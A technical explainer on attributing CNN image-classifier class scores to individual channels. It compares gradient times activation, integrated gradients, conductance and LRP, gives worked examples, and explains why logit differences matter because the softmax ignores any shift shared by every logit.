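# Attributing Class-Specific Behaviour to Individual Channels in Convolutional Image Classifiers

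## Channels, class scores and the ways a channel can matter

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare such networks. The network has a dozen or more layers between the photograph and the scores. Each layer computes tens to thousands of *channels*, which are grids of numbers recording where in the image some pattern occurs. The network learns these patterns during training without anyone specifying them, and many correspond to things people have words for, like fur, snow or wheels.

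Attributing class-specific behaviour to channels means finding out which channels raise or lower a given class's score, and what in the image they respond to when they do. Heatmaps, a more familiar kind of explanation, mark the pixels that matter for a prediction, but they can't always show what about those pixels matters. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird called the northern flicker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, but a viewer still can't tell whether the colour of the red stripe, its shape or both led to the prediction. Channels are a natural place to look for that information.

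### One image, two networks

Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and run it through VGG-16, a network of the family that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, introduced. The photograph enters as three grids, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 *filters*. A filter is a small block of learned weights, here 3 by 3 positions and deep enough to cover every incoming grid, so 27 weights in this layer. At each position of the image the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath them and adds up the products plus a constant, the bias. A step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative result with zero. Each filter produces one channel in this way, and the channel's values on one particular image are its *activation map*. For channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*):

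$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_j\sum_{u,v} w_{k,j}(u,v)\,a'_j(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

where $a'_j$ is grid *j* of the layer below. The weights can be negative, although the activations cannot.

Later layers do the same to the previous layer's channels. Five max-pooling steps each halve the height and width of the grids by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 values, and each of its filters has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. A single value there depends on a large patch of the photograph, so the channel can respond to a whole object. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took a VGG-16 that classifies 365 kinds of scene and compared its channels with 1,825 visual concepts. In the last convolutional layer they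 found channels that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One channel responds to airplanes, though no training label named airplanes as objects.

VGG-16 ends with three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The first two have 4,096 values each, with a ReLU after each, and the third has 1,000 values, one per class. These 1,000 numbers are the *logits*. They can be positive or negative and have no fixed range. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

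$$P_c=\frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(S_{c'})}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class *c*. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

ResNet-50, one of the networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), turns the same photograph into 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 values. Unlike VGG, it has shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. A channel at the end of a block is therefore the sum of a filter's output and the value carried by the shortcut, after a ReLU. The more important difference here is that ResNet-50 has no hidden fully connected layers. It replaces each activation map with its mean over the 49 positions, a step called global average pooling, and one linear layer turns the 2,048 means into 1,000 logits. *Network In Network*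 (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) had proposed this pooling as a substitute for fully connected layers, which are prone to overfitting, but fed the means directly into the softmax.

### Active, contributing, needed

Calling a channel "the ski resort channel" could mean that it is active on images of ski resorts (*selectivity*), that it raises the ski resort score on a particular image (*contribution*), or that the network gets worse at recognising ski resorts without it (*necessity*). Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

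Selectivity is the easiest to measure, because it needs only activations and labels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, average a channel over all positions, then over all images of each class, and compare the class with the highest mean to the mean of the rest:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

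The index is 0 for a channel with the same average activity on every class and 1 for a channel that is active on only one class. Replacing the top class with any other class gives the channel's selectivity for that class.

A channel can be selective for a class without supporting it, as an invented example shows. In a network with 1,000 classes that ends, like ResNet, with global average pooling and a single linear layer, one channel responds to railway track. Its mean activation is 1.8 on images of steam locomotives, 2.0 on images of electric locomotives and 0.1 on each of the other 998 classes. Its selectivity for "steam locomotive" is about 0.89, high enough that anyone going by activation would label it a steam locomotive channel. But training produced a weight of −0.2 from this channel to "steam locomotive" and +0.9 to "electric locomotive", perhaps because chimneys and smoke were already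 enough to identify steam locomotives. On a typical photograph of a steam locomotive, the channel therefore adds 1.8 × −0.2 = −0.36 to the "steam locomotive" logit and 1.8 × 0.9 = +1.62 to the "electric locomotive" logit.

Showing that channels are necessary for recognising a class requires switching them off, rerunning the network on held-out images and counting the errors. Bau and colleagues did this for the task of telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. With all 512 channels of the last convolutional layer in place, accuracy was 81.4%. Switching off the four most important channels, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered it to 64.0%. Switching off the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept only those twenty channels and switched off the other 492,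 ski resort accuracy was 77.7%.

Morcos and colleagues found that a channel's selectivity mostly doesn't predict its necessity. In their networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the rank correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. However, they measured damage as the loss over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured it for each class separately. They removed one channel that responds to beds from a scene-classifying version of AlexNet, an older and smaller network. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops,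 so heavy damage to a handful of the 365 classes barely changes it. Selectivity did predict damage in their data when damage was measured by the worst-hit class. The two papers' results are compatible, and together they make a good case for always naming the class when describing a channel as necessary.

Redundancy can also make a channel unnecessary even though it contributes to a class score. If two channels respond to the same thing and each adds 1.5 to a logit that leads its nearest rival by 4, removing either one leaves the network's answer unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise this objection to experiments that remove one channel at a time in *Selectivity considered harmful*. If several channels share a property the network depends on, removing any one of them may have little effect. They instead added a term to the training objective that penalises selectivity. A ResNet20 trained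 this way on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy with average selectivity cut by a factor of about 2.5. This shows that a network can learn to classify with much less selective channels, but it seems to me a weaker guide to what a selective channel does in a network trained without the penalty.

### The input side and the output side

A channel has an input side, which is what excites or suppresses it in an image, and an output side, which is how its values affect later layers. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow the terms receptive field and projective field from neuroscience for these two sides, and define a channel's contribution as their composition. Activation reflects only the input side. Two channels could have identical activation maps on every image and still feed into the next layer with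 opposite weights. Achtibat and colleagues describe a close example, in which several channels all respond to buttons and keys but count for or against "laptop computer" and "remote control" in opposite ways.

A very active channel can lower the class score, because the weights that carry its activation onward can have either sign. This is easy to miss after a ReLU, where activations are zero or positive and a map of them looks like a map of evidence in favour of the class. Melander and colleagues computed a signed contribution for every channel in selected blocks of ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the highest logit on each image as the output. At every depth they examined, contributions were sparser than activations. On a given image, many channels were active, but comparatively few accounted for most of the effect. They also found that a channel in the early layers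 tends to have positive and negative contributions of similar size at different positions of the same image. Its sum over positions can therefore be near zero even when it has large effects of opposite sign. The positive and negative parts became progressively less correlated in deeper layers.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show in *What is Missing?* that a channel can respond to what is absent from an image as well as to what is visible in it. By their definition, a channel encodes the *absence* of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the channel's activation. Such a channel needs a negative weight from a channel in the previous layer that detects the concept, and some source of positive input, so that it is active when the concept is missing. Their example is the Irish setter, a dog that closely resembles the Sussex spaniel. A network can gather evidence for "Irish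 setter" from the presence of a setter's snout and feet and from the absence of a spaniel's snout.

A gallery of the images that most excite such a channel would contain no spaniel snouts, so a viewer could not guess from it that snouts were involved. Hesse and colleagues suggest searching for the inputs that *minimise* the channel's activation before the ReLU, because after the ReLU both a suppressed channel and one that was never excited have an activation of zero.

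### Where the contribution is exact

For most layers, computing a contribution takes some method of approximation, and the methods can disagree. The last layer of a network like ResNet-50 is the exception. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) gives the usual final layer as *y* = *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is nowadays most often the result of global average pooling. Written out for one class *c*, with $F_k$ for the mean of channel *k* over its 49 positions:

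$$S_c=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c F_k,\qquad F_k=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}a_k(x,y)$$

The contribution of channel *k* to the logit of class *c* is $w_k^c F_k$, the channel's weight for that class times its pooled activation. The 2,048 contributions and the bias sum exactly to the logit. The bias is the same for every image and is not part of any channel's contribution.

Since $F_k$ is never negative, any nonzero contribution has the same sign as the weight, so a channel in this layer that counts against a class on one image never counts in its favour on another. Setting the channel to zero changes the logit by exactly the contribution, with the sign reversed. Whether the network then gives a wrong answer also depends on the other logits, so a channel can contribute to a correct answer without being necessary for it. A silent channel contributes nothing, which can mislead. For example, a last-layer channel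 might detect spaniel snouts and have a strong negative weight to "Irish setter". On a photograph of a setter, its activation and contribution are both zero, even though the setter's score would have been lower had the channel been active. A channel that encodes the absence of the snout, with a positive weight, would make a positive contribution on the same photograph. The two arrangements can distinguish the breeds about equally well, but only the second has a nonzero contribution on this image.

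Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) made early use of this decomposition in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They set the bias to zero, having found that it made little or no difference to accuracy, and swapped the order of the two sums to get a score for each image position instead of each channel. These scores form the class activation map, for which the paper is known. Near the end, they also ranked channels by their weight to a class and called the top ones its "class-specific units". For "lakeland terrier" these included detectors of dog faces and body fur, for "living room" detectors of sofas, tables and fireplaces, and for "classroom" detectors of blackboards, chairs and tables. The ranking uses only the weight, which belongs to the channel's output side, so a channel can rank highest for a class even if it is seldom active on that class's images. They also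 show only the top three channels per class, which excludes those with strongly negative weights.

None of this works for the channels of an unmodified VGG-16. Two hidden layers with ReLUs lie between its last convolution and its logits, and whether a given hidden value passes through or becomes zero depends on all 512 channels together, so no single weight connects a channel to a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues therefore altered the network. They removed the fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels and average pooling, and trained the result further. VGG's top prediction was then wrong for 33.4% of ImageNet validation images, a modest increase from 31.2%. However, the exact contributions describe the altered network, and explaining the original still requires methods for deeper layers.

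An analyst first chooses the output to explain, such as one logit or the difference between two, and computes each channel's signed contribution to it. The analyst then compares the leading channels that activate together, checks whether any of them serve unrelated classes, and finally tests the resulting explanation by removing channels.

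## Computing a channel's contribution to a class score

The exact calculation for ResNet-50's last layer doesn't work for channels that have nonlinear layers between them and the logits. Three common methods for these channels are gradient times activation, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each gives one signed number per channel, but they can give different numbers for the same channel on the same image.

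A small example shows why. Suppose that a neuron receives two channels, each reduced to a single value, and computes

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$$

On some image both channels have the value 1, so *y* = 1. Setting either or both to zero makes *y* zero. Both channels are necessary for the neuron's output, so it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between them.

### Gradient times activation

The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation changes slightly and the rest of its layer stays fixed. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for every activation in a layer. Multiplying each rate by the activation itself and adding over positions gives one number per channel:

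$$C_k^c=\sum_{x,y}a_k(x,y)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(x,y)}$$

The gradient takes the place of the last-layer weight. For ResNet-50's final channels, it equals $w_k^c/49$ at every position, so the formula gives the exact contribution $w_k^cF_k$. In earlier layers, the gradient depends on the image because each ReLU between the channel and the output blocks it wherever the ReLU's input is negative. A channel can therefore raise a class's score on one image and lower it on another. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) use this formula on ResNet-50 in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They chose it for its simplicity, found that it worked well enough, and name LRP and integrated gradients as possible replacements.

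In the example the neuron is active, so both gradients are 1, and so are both contributions. Each contribution equals the drop in *y* when that channel alone is switched off. But the contributions add up to 2, while *y* is only 1, and switching off both channels lowers *y* by only 1. The method assumes that *y* keeps changing at its current rate as activations fall to zero, which is true here when either channel is switched off alone but not when both are.

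The assumption can fail for a single channel as well. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe a network that doubles its input, *y* = 2*x*, and then caps the result at 1. At *x* = 1 the hidden value *y* is 2, the output is stuck at 1 and the gradient is zero. Gradient times activation therefore gives *y* no credit, although the whole output depends on it. This is called *saturation*. The opposite error is overshoot. A neuron that computes ReLU(*y* − 1) outputs 0.01 when *y* = 1.01, but gradient times activation credits *y* with 1.01. (Dhamdhere and colleagues place *y* just below 1 in their version, where the gradient is actually zero. The problem appears just above.)

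### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a *baseline* to the actual image, instead of using the gradient at only one point. The baseline is a state chosen to represent the absence of information. The method was designed to score pixels, but it can be applied to channels in two ways.

The simpler way treats the hidden layer as if it were the input. All activations in the layer move together in a straight line from their baseline values $a'$ to their actual values $a$:

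$$C_k^c=\sum_{x,y}\big(a_k(x,y)-a'_k(x,y)\big)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(x,y)}\bigg|_{a'+\alpha(a-a')}d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients raises both channels together from 0 to 1. The neuron outputs 0 and its gradient is zero until the channels reach 0.5, after which the gradient is 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so each channel gets 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which is the change in the output between the baseline and the image. This property is called *completeness*. Each attribution is a share of the channels' joint effect, so it does not match the effect of removing one channel, which is 1.

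Dhamdhere and colleagues' *conductance* takes the path through image space instead. The image fades in from a baseline image, often a black one, and the activations follow wherever the network takes them. For a single activation *a*, with $x_i$ for pixel *i* of the image and $x'_i$ for the same pixel of the baseline:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(a)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

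Each term measures one pixel's influence on the logit through *a*. A channel's conductance is the sum over its positions. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this slow to compute, so they limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that there is no need to go through the pixels one at a time. If the sum moves inside the integral, the terms $\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}(x_i-x'_i)$ add up, by the chain rule, to the rate at which *a* itself changes along the path. What remains is

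$$\mathrm{Cond}(a)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a}\bigg|_{t}\big(a^{(t)}-a^{(t-1)}\big)$$

To compute a channel's contribution to a class score, we make *n* blends between the baseline and the photograph, run each through the network, and record the activations and gradients. We then multiply each gradient by the change in activation since the previous blend and add up the products.

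Melander and colleagues show that if the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations stays constant along the path, conductance reduces to that gradient times the activation's change from the baseline. With the same baseline, conductance and gradient times activation therefore differ only because of the nonlinear layers above the channel. The difference should usually be smaller near the output, where fewer of these layers remain.

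The two paths can still divide the credit differently. The straight line through the hidden layer may pass through combinations of activations that no image produces, whereas every point on the image path comes from an image, though possibly an unnaturally dark one. Melander and colleagues prefer the image path for a different reason: the same calculation can also divide a channel's contribution among the pixels.

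The baseline also affects what the sign of a channel's conductance means. Suppose a channel supports the class throughout the path but is more active on the black image than on the photograph. Its activation falls along the path while its gradient stays positive, so its conductance is negative. This negative value means that the photograph contains less of what the channel detects than the black image does, not that the channel counts against the class.

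### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts from the logit and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides their shares among the neurons below them, and so on. Let $a_i$ be an activation and $w_{ij}$ its weight to neuron *j* in the next layer. The input *i* then supplies $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ towards the neuron's total $z_j$. If neuron *j* has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule is

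$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_jR_{i\leftarrow j}$$

LRP initially sets the chosen class's relevance to its logit and every other class's to zero. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. When the backward pass reaches the layer of interest, summing the relevance over all of a channel's positions gives the channel's score. Achtibat and colleagues point out that LRP already computes these hidden-layer scores when it produces a heatmap, and that most earlier work ignored them.

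Because the shares of each neuron add up to the whole, no relevance appears or disappears between layers:

$$\sum_iR_i=\sum_jR_j\sum_i\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}=\sum_jR_j$$

This property is called *conservation*, and it requires $z_j$ to equal the sum of the parts being distributed. Most neurons also have a bias, which must then be treated as another input with its own share. In the example, the three parts are 1, 1 and −1 and the total is 1, so LRP gives each channel 1 and the bias −1. The three shares add up to the output, but the channels alone add up to 2. On this reading, each channel supplied one unit of evidence and the bias cancelled one unit. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would make $z_j=2$ and give each channel 0.5, so it is worth checking how a particular program handles biases.

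It is no accident that LRP and gradient times activation both give 1 and 1. With the basic rule, and with biases counted, they agree for every channel in an ordinary ReLU network. Dividing the LRP rule by $a_i$ gives

$$\frac{R_i}{a_i}=\sum_jw_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

and for an active neuron $z_j$ equals its activation $a_j$. The ratio of relevance to activation therefore passes down the network by the same formula as the gradient, starting from 1 at the logit in both cases. Basic LRP inherits the strengths and weaknesses of gradient times activation, and the case for LRP as a separate method has to rest on its modified rules.

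The basic rule can assign very large relevance values when $z_j$ is close to zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives +10 from one channel and −9.9 from another, for a total of 0.1. The basic rule gives the channels 100 and −99. The *epsilon rule* limits this by adding a small number to the denominator. Adding 0.1 gives the channels 50 and −49.5, but half of the neuron's relevance is lost, so conservation is only approximate.

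A more drastic solution passes on positive parts only. With $z_{ij}^+$ for $z_{ij}$ when it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

The two channels now get 1 and 0. These scores are much steadier, but the second channel's score doesn't reflect that it opposed the neuron almost as strongly as the first supported it. If the logit is positive and every layer uses this rule, no channel can have negative relevance, so a score of zero could mean that the channel was silent, didn't matter or counted against the class. Some rules of this kind also give nearly the same result whichever class is being explained, a problem the next section covers. The *gamma rule* is a compromise that gives positive weights extra influence. It is the same as the basic rule when gamma is zero and approaches the positive-only rule as gamma grows.

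People often use different rules in different parts of a network. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) cites an analysis that found no single ideal rule and notes that LRP therefore needs a combination designed by hand for each model. A channel's relevance depends on the rules used in the layers above it. In VGG-16, an analyst could use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutions, and channels in the last convolutional layer could still have negative relevance. The button channels that Achtibat and colleagues studied are in that layer, and they could have negative scores for "laptop computer" or "remote control" only because the rules above them allow negative relevance.

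*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) removes some of the engineering work of applying LRP. Its algorithm, DynamicLRP, applies LRP to a network's primitive tensor operations, and the paper claims that this extends the method to arbitrary architectures. However, this doesn't establish which LRP rule gives the right sign.

### Which layer, and which baseline

Late layers are the safest place to start because fewer nonlinear steps separate them from the class score, and their channels tend to correspond to larger and more recognisable things. Melander and colleagues removed groups of channels from ResNet-50, choosing them by their contributions, and found that the damage became sharply more selective for the intended class between the sixth and seventh blocks. An early layer may still be the right choice for questions about colour or texture.

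Completeness holds separately for each layer, so contributions from different layers shouldn't be added together. It also fails if some of the signal bypasses the chosen layer. Melander and colleagues note this problem in vision transformers, where shortcuts can carry information around a component. Removing one such component entirely lowered performance by only about 10%. ResNet-50 has shortcuts too, so channels inside its blocks have the same problem. Measuring at the end of the block, after the shortcut has been added back in, avoids it.

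A channel's contribution is relative to a baseline. Setting the hidden activations to zero is simple and matches the common experiment of switching channels off. But zero may be a very unusual state for a channel that is almost always active. The channel's average activation is then a more natural baseline, and the contribution measures what is unusual about this image. If both channels in the example average 0.8, the output at the baseline is 0.6, and integrated gradients splits the remaining 0.4 equally, giving each channel 0.2. With this baseline, a channel that is essential on every image could score close to zero.

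Dhamdhere et al. and Shrikumar et al. both use a black image as the baseline. It is a real input, but it isn't neutral, because biases can keep some channels active on it. A channel that responds to plain dark surfaces might also be as active on the black image as on a photograph of a black object, and so may get little credit. If there is no other reason to prefer a baseline, it makes sense to choose the one that matches the planned removal experiment, so that the prediction and the test concern the same change.

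### Integration steps and sums over positions

Integrated gradients approximates an integral with a finite number of steps, and using too few brings back the errors the method is supposed to fix. With one step, the example gives 1 and 1, the same as gradient times activation. With five steps, it gives 0.6 and 0.6, which is much closer to 0.5.

Melander and colleagues use 10 steps as their standard. Shrikumar and colleagues compared 10 steps with 100 on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, by checking how well the contributions predicted the effect of resetting a tenth of a layer's neurons. The average error was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100 in the first convolutional layer, and 255.5 and 255.7 in the second. The extra steps did not reduce the error on this network, although a deep ImageNet classifier could need more than 10. Completeness can be used to check any network,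 because more steps are needed if the contributions don't add up to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's.

All three methods first compute a number for every position in a channel, and summing these numbers loses information. If a channel contributes +3.0 on the left side of an image and −2.9 on the right, its total is 0.1, about the same as for a channel that contributes nothing. Melander and colleagues found this cancellation in early layers.

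A channel's positive and negative contributions at different positions can cancel when they are summed. Keeping the positive sum, the negative sum and the total for each channel solves this, as long as the contributions are split by sign before they are added. Melander and colleagues split them first when they compare positive and negative effects across layers. A formula in their supplement instead sums over positions and then separates channels with positive totals from those with negative totals, which can't recover contributions that have already cancelled. They also use only the positive contributions to look for groups of cooperating channels. That suits a search for what drives a prediction, but identifying channels that lower a class score requires the negative contributions too.

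### Cost and noise

Gradient times activation and LRP need one forward and one backward pass per image. Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, although the straight-line version only reruns the part of the network above the chosen layer. Ten steps can take less than ten times as long as gradient times activation. On a single graphics card, Melander and colleagues computed contributions for 16 layers of ResNet-50 on 50,000 images in 4.1 hours (293 milliseconds per image) with 10-step integrated gradients, and in 1.3 hours (93 milliseconds per image) with a version of gradient times activation. At these speeds, running time is a weak reason to avoid integrated gradients for a few thousand images.

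Methods that avoid gradients require more computation. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* describes one that scores each channel with an extra forward pass, which would mean 512 passes per image for VGG-16's last convolutional layer and 2,048 for ResNet-50's. The method also applies a softmax to the scores, which makes every channel's weight positive and discards the sign of its score.

Noise is a more serious weakness of gradient times activation. Melander and colleagues describe the method as prone to noisy fluctuations because it depends on the gradient at a single point. Averaging the gradient along a path reduces the noise, and so do some LRP rules. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports sensitivity scores, where a lower score means that the explanation changes less when the input changes slightly. The average score was 1.07 for the plain gradient, 0.98 and 0.97 for two versions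 of LRP with the epsilon rule, and 0.58 and 0.49 for two versions with the gamma rule. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over 50 noisy copies of an image, scored about 0.6.

These scores appear to be for pixel heatmaps, so they are only indirect evidence about channels, but their pattern is expected from the algebra. The epsilon rule stays close to the basic rule, and its noise stays close to the gradient's. The gamma rule is steadier because it favours positive parts, which also makes it less suitable for finding channels that oppose a class.

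### Do the numbers predict what the network does?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to be complete pass trivially when completeness is used to measure their quality. In the example, giving the first channel all of the credit and the second none would also add up to 1. A better test is to change the network and compare the result with what the contributions predicted.

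Dhamdhere and colleagues removed highly ranked channels one at a time from GoogLeNet, an older convolutional classifier, on 100 ImageNet photographs and correlated the drop in the top logit with each method's scores. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. The low correlation for activation alone is a strong argument against ranking channels by how active they are. The high correlation for gradient times activation is less impressive than it looks because, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge, removing one channel at a time is much like measuring a gradient with a large step. The same thing happens in the example, where the single-removal effects are both 1.

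Other tests in the paper favour conductance. Removing the channels with the highest conductance changed the prediction after 3.7 channels on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. The researchers also trained small classifiers to distinguish five classes using only a few channels selected by each method. Over four such tasks, five channels chosen by conductance gave 68.9% accuracy, against 56.9% for gradient times activation and 46.5% for activation. With 20 channels, conductance and gradient times activation were much closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%. The classifier test measures whether the channels carry information about a class, not whether the network uses it.

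When Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons instead, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times difference from the baseline. In the digit network's second convolutional layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3 respectively. The researchers warn against expecting the same result in other networks, where saturation can be much worse. DeepLIFT, a related method that passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, did better than both, with an error of 145.7 in its default setting.

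More recent comparisons mostly favour methods that use gradients, though few score channels against a class logit. *NeurFlow* (2025) tested scores for how strongly neurons in GoogLeNet affect one another. Integrated gradients correlated better with measured effects than LRP, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, and about as well as Gradient SHAP. *From What to How* (2025) removed and restored hidden components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that gradient-based scores worked best overall and activation strength worked poorly. All the methods that depend on reference images did significantly worse when their scores came from random images instead of the one being explained. The CLIP models tested were vision transformers, so the ranking of methods may not carry over exactly to convolutional networks.

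Melander and colleagues showed that ResNet-50 stopped recognising a class after fewer channels were removed when they chose groups of channels using integrated-gradients contributions rather than activations. This supports using contributions in general, but they didn't compare integrated gradients with gradient times activation, so the result doesn't show that integrated gradients is the better of the two.

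Agreement between two methods of computing contribution may not be a good reason to trust a channel's score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored hidden features in a text-sentiment task and found that agreement among methods didn't track agreement with the effects of actual interventions. Averaging also removed the advantage that scores for individual examples had in predicting the direction of an effect, so it is safer to check the sign on each image before averaging over a class. The task is far from image classification, but the same problem could also arise there, since gradient times activation and integrated gradients both depend on the same gradients and can share their errors. Disagreement between them is more informative, because it means that the layers above the channel behave nonlinearly on this image or that the two methods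 used different baselines. In either case, the channel should be tested by removal before anyone relies on its score.

| Method | Do contributions sum to the output? | Can they be negative? | Cost per image | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | Not in general | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | Noise, saturation and overshoot |
| Integrated gradients, straight line in the hidden layer | Yes, to the change from the baseline | Yes | One pair of partial passes per step | May pass through activations that no image produces |
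| Conductance (path through images) | Yes, to the change from the baseline | Yes | One pair of full passes per step | Size and sign depend on the baseline image |
| LRP, basic rule | Yes, if biases get a share | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | Unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel |
| LRP, positive parts only | Yes, if biases are left out | No, if the logit is positive and every layer uses the rule | One forward and one backward pass | Hides channels that oppose the class |

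## Reading the sign when two classes compete

A negative contribution to the "laptop computer" logit means that a channel lowers that logit relative to the analyst's chosen baseline. The channel can still make the answer "laptop computer" more likely, because the network picks the class with the highest logit. For example, a channel that lowers the laptop logit by 1 and every other logit by 4 favours "laptop computer". A positive contribution doesn't favour it if the channel raises every other logit by the same amount.

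### The laptop and the remote control

In this invented example, a network distinguishes only laptops from remote controls. It has no biases and ends with global average pooling and one linear layer. Three of its channels are active on a photograph of a laptop. One responds to round buttons, another to rectangular keys, and the third to a texture that the keys of both devices share.

| Channel | Pooled activation | Laptop weight | Remote-control weight | Contribution to laptop | Contribution to remote control | Difference |
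|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round buttons | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Rectangular keys | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Shared key texture | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total (logit) | | | | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With two classes, the softmax gives "laptop computer" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})\approx0.82$, where 1.5 is the difference between the logits.

The texture channel supplies half of the laptop logit, but it adds the same amount to the remote control logit. Switching it off therefore lowers both logits by 2 and leaves the probability at 0.82. The round-button channel lowers the laptop logit by only 1, but it also raises the remote control logit by 2, so it shifts the difference between them by 3 in favour of the remote control.

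Adding 0.75 to both classes' weights from the round-button channel changes the channel's contribution to the laptop logit from −1 to 2 × 0.25 = +0.5, and its contribution to the remote-control logit from 2 to 3.5. The logits are now 5.5 and 4, but the channel's difference is still −3, the total difference is still 1.5, and the probability is still 0.82. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original on every image. Yet anyone who looked only at the laptop logit would conclude that round buttons count against laptops in the original network and in favour of them in the altered one.

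This is possible because the softmax cancels any quantity *t* that every logit shares:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c+t)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(S_{c'}+t)}=\frac{e^{t}\exp(S_c)}{e^{t}\sum_{c'}\exp(S_{c'})}=P_c$$

The quantity can vary from image to image, as long as it is the same for every class. Raising all of channel *k*'s weights by δ adds $t=\delta F_k$. The predictions therefore don't determine the sign of a channel's contribution to a single logit. They do determine its contribution to a logit difference, because $S_t-S_s=\log(P_t/P_s)$. The *pairwise contrast* between class *t* and class *s* is

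$$D_k^{t,s}=C_k^t-C_k^s$$

Gradient times activation and integrated gradients give the same result whether the analyst subtracts a channel's contributions to the two classes or applies the method once to the score difference $S_t-S_s$. If the two contributions have opposite signs, as with the button-and-key channels that Achtibat and colleagues studied, the signs alone show which class the channel favours. If they have the same sign, the analyst needs the difference to tell.

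### How arbitrary one logit is in practice

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the loss unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. The paper concludes that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

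Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrate the problem in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* by altering VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They summed the activations of all channels at the top left position of its final pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged. They then applied Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by summing activation maps, each weighted by the average gradient of a class score. When they used the logit as the class score, the altered network's heatmap highlighted the top left corner of the image for both "soccer ball" and "maze". When they used the probability, the heatmaps were the same as the original network's. This alteration can distort channel scores just as easily, because at the pooling layer it adds 10 times a channel's corner activation to its contribution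 to every class.

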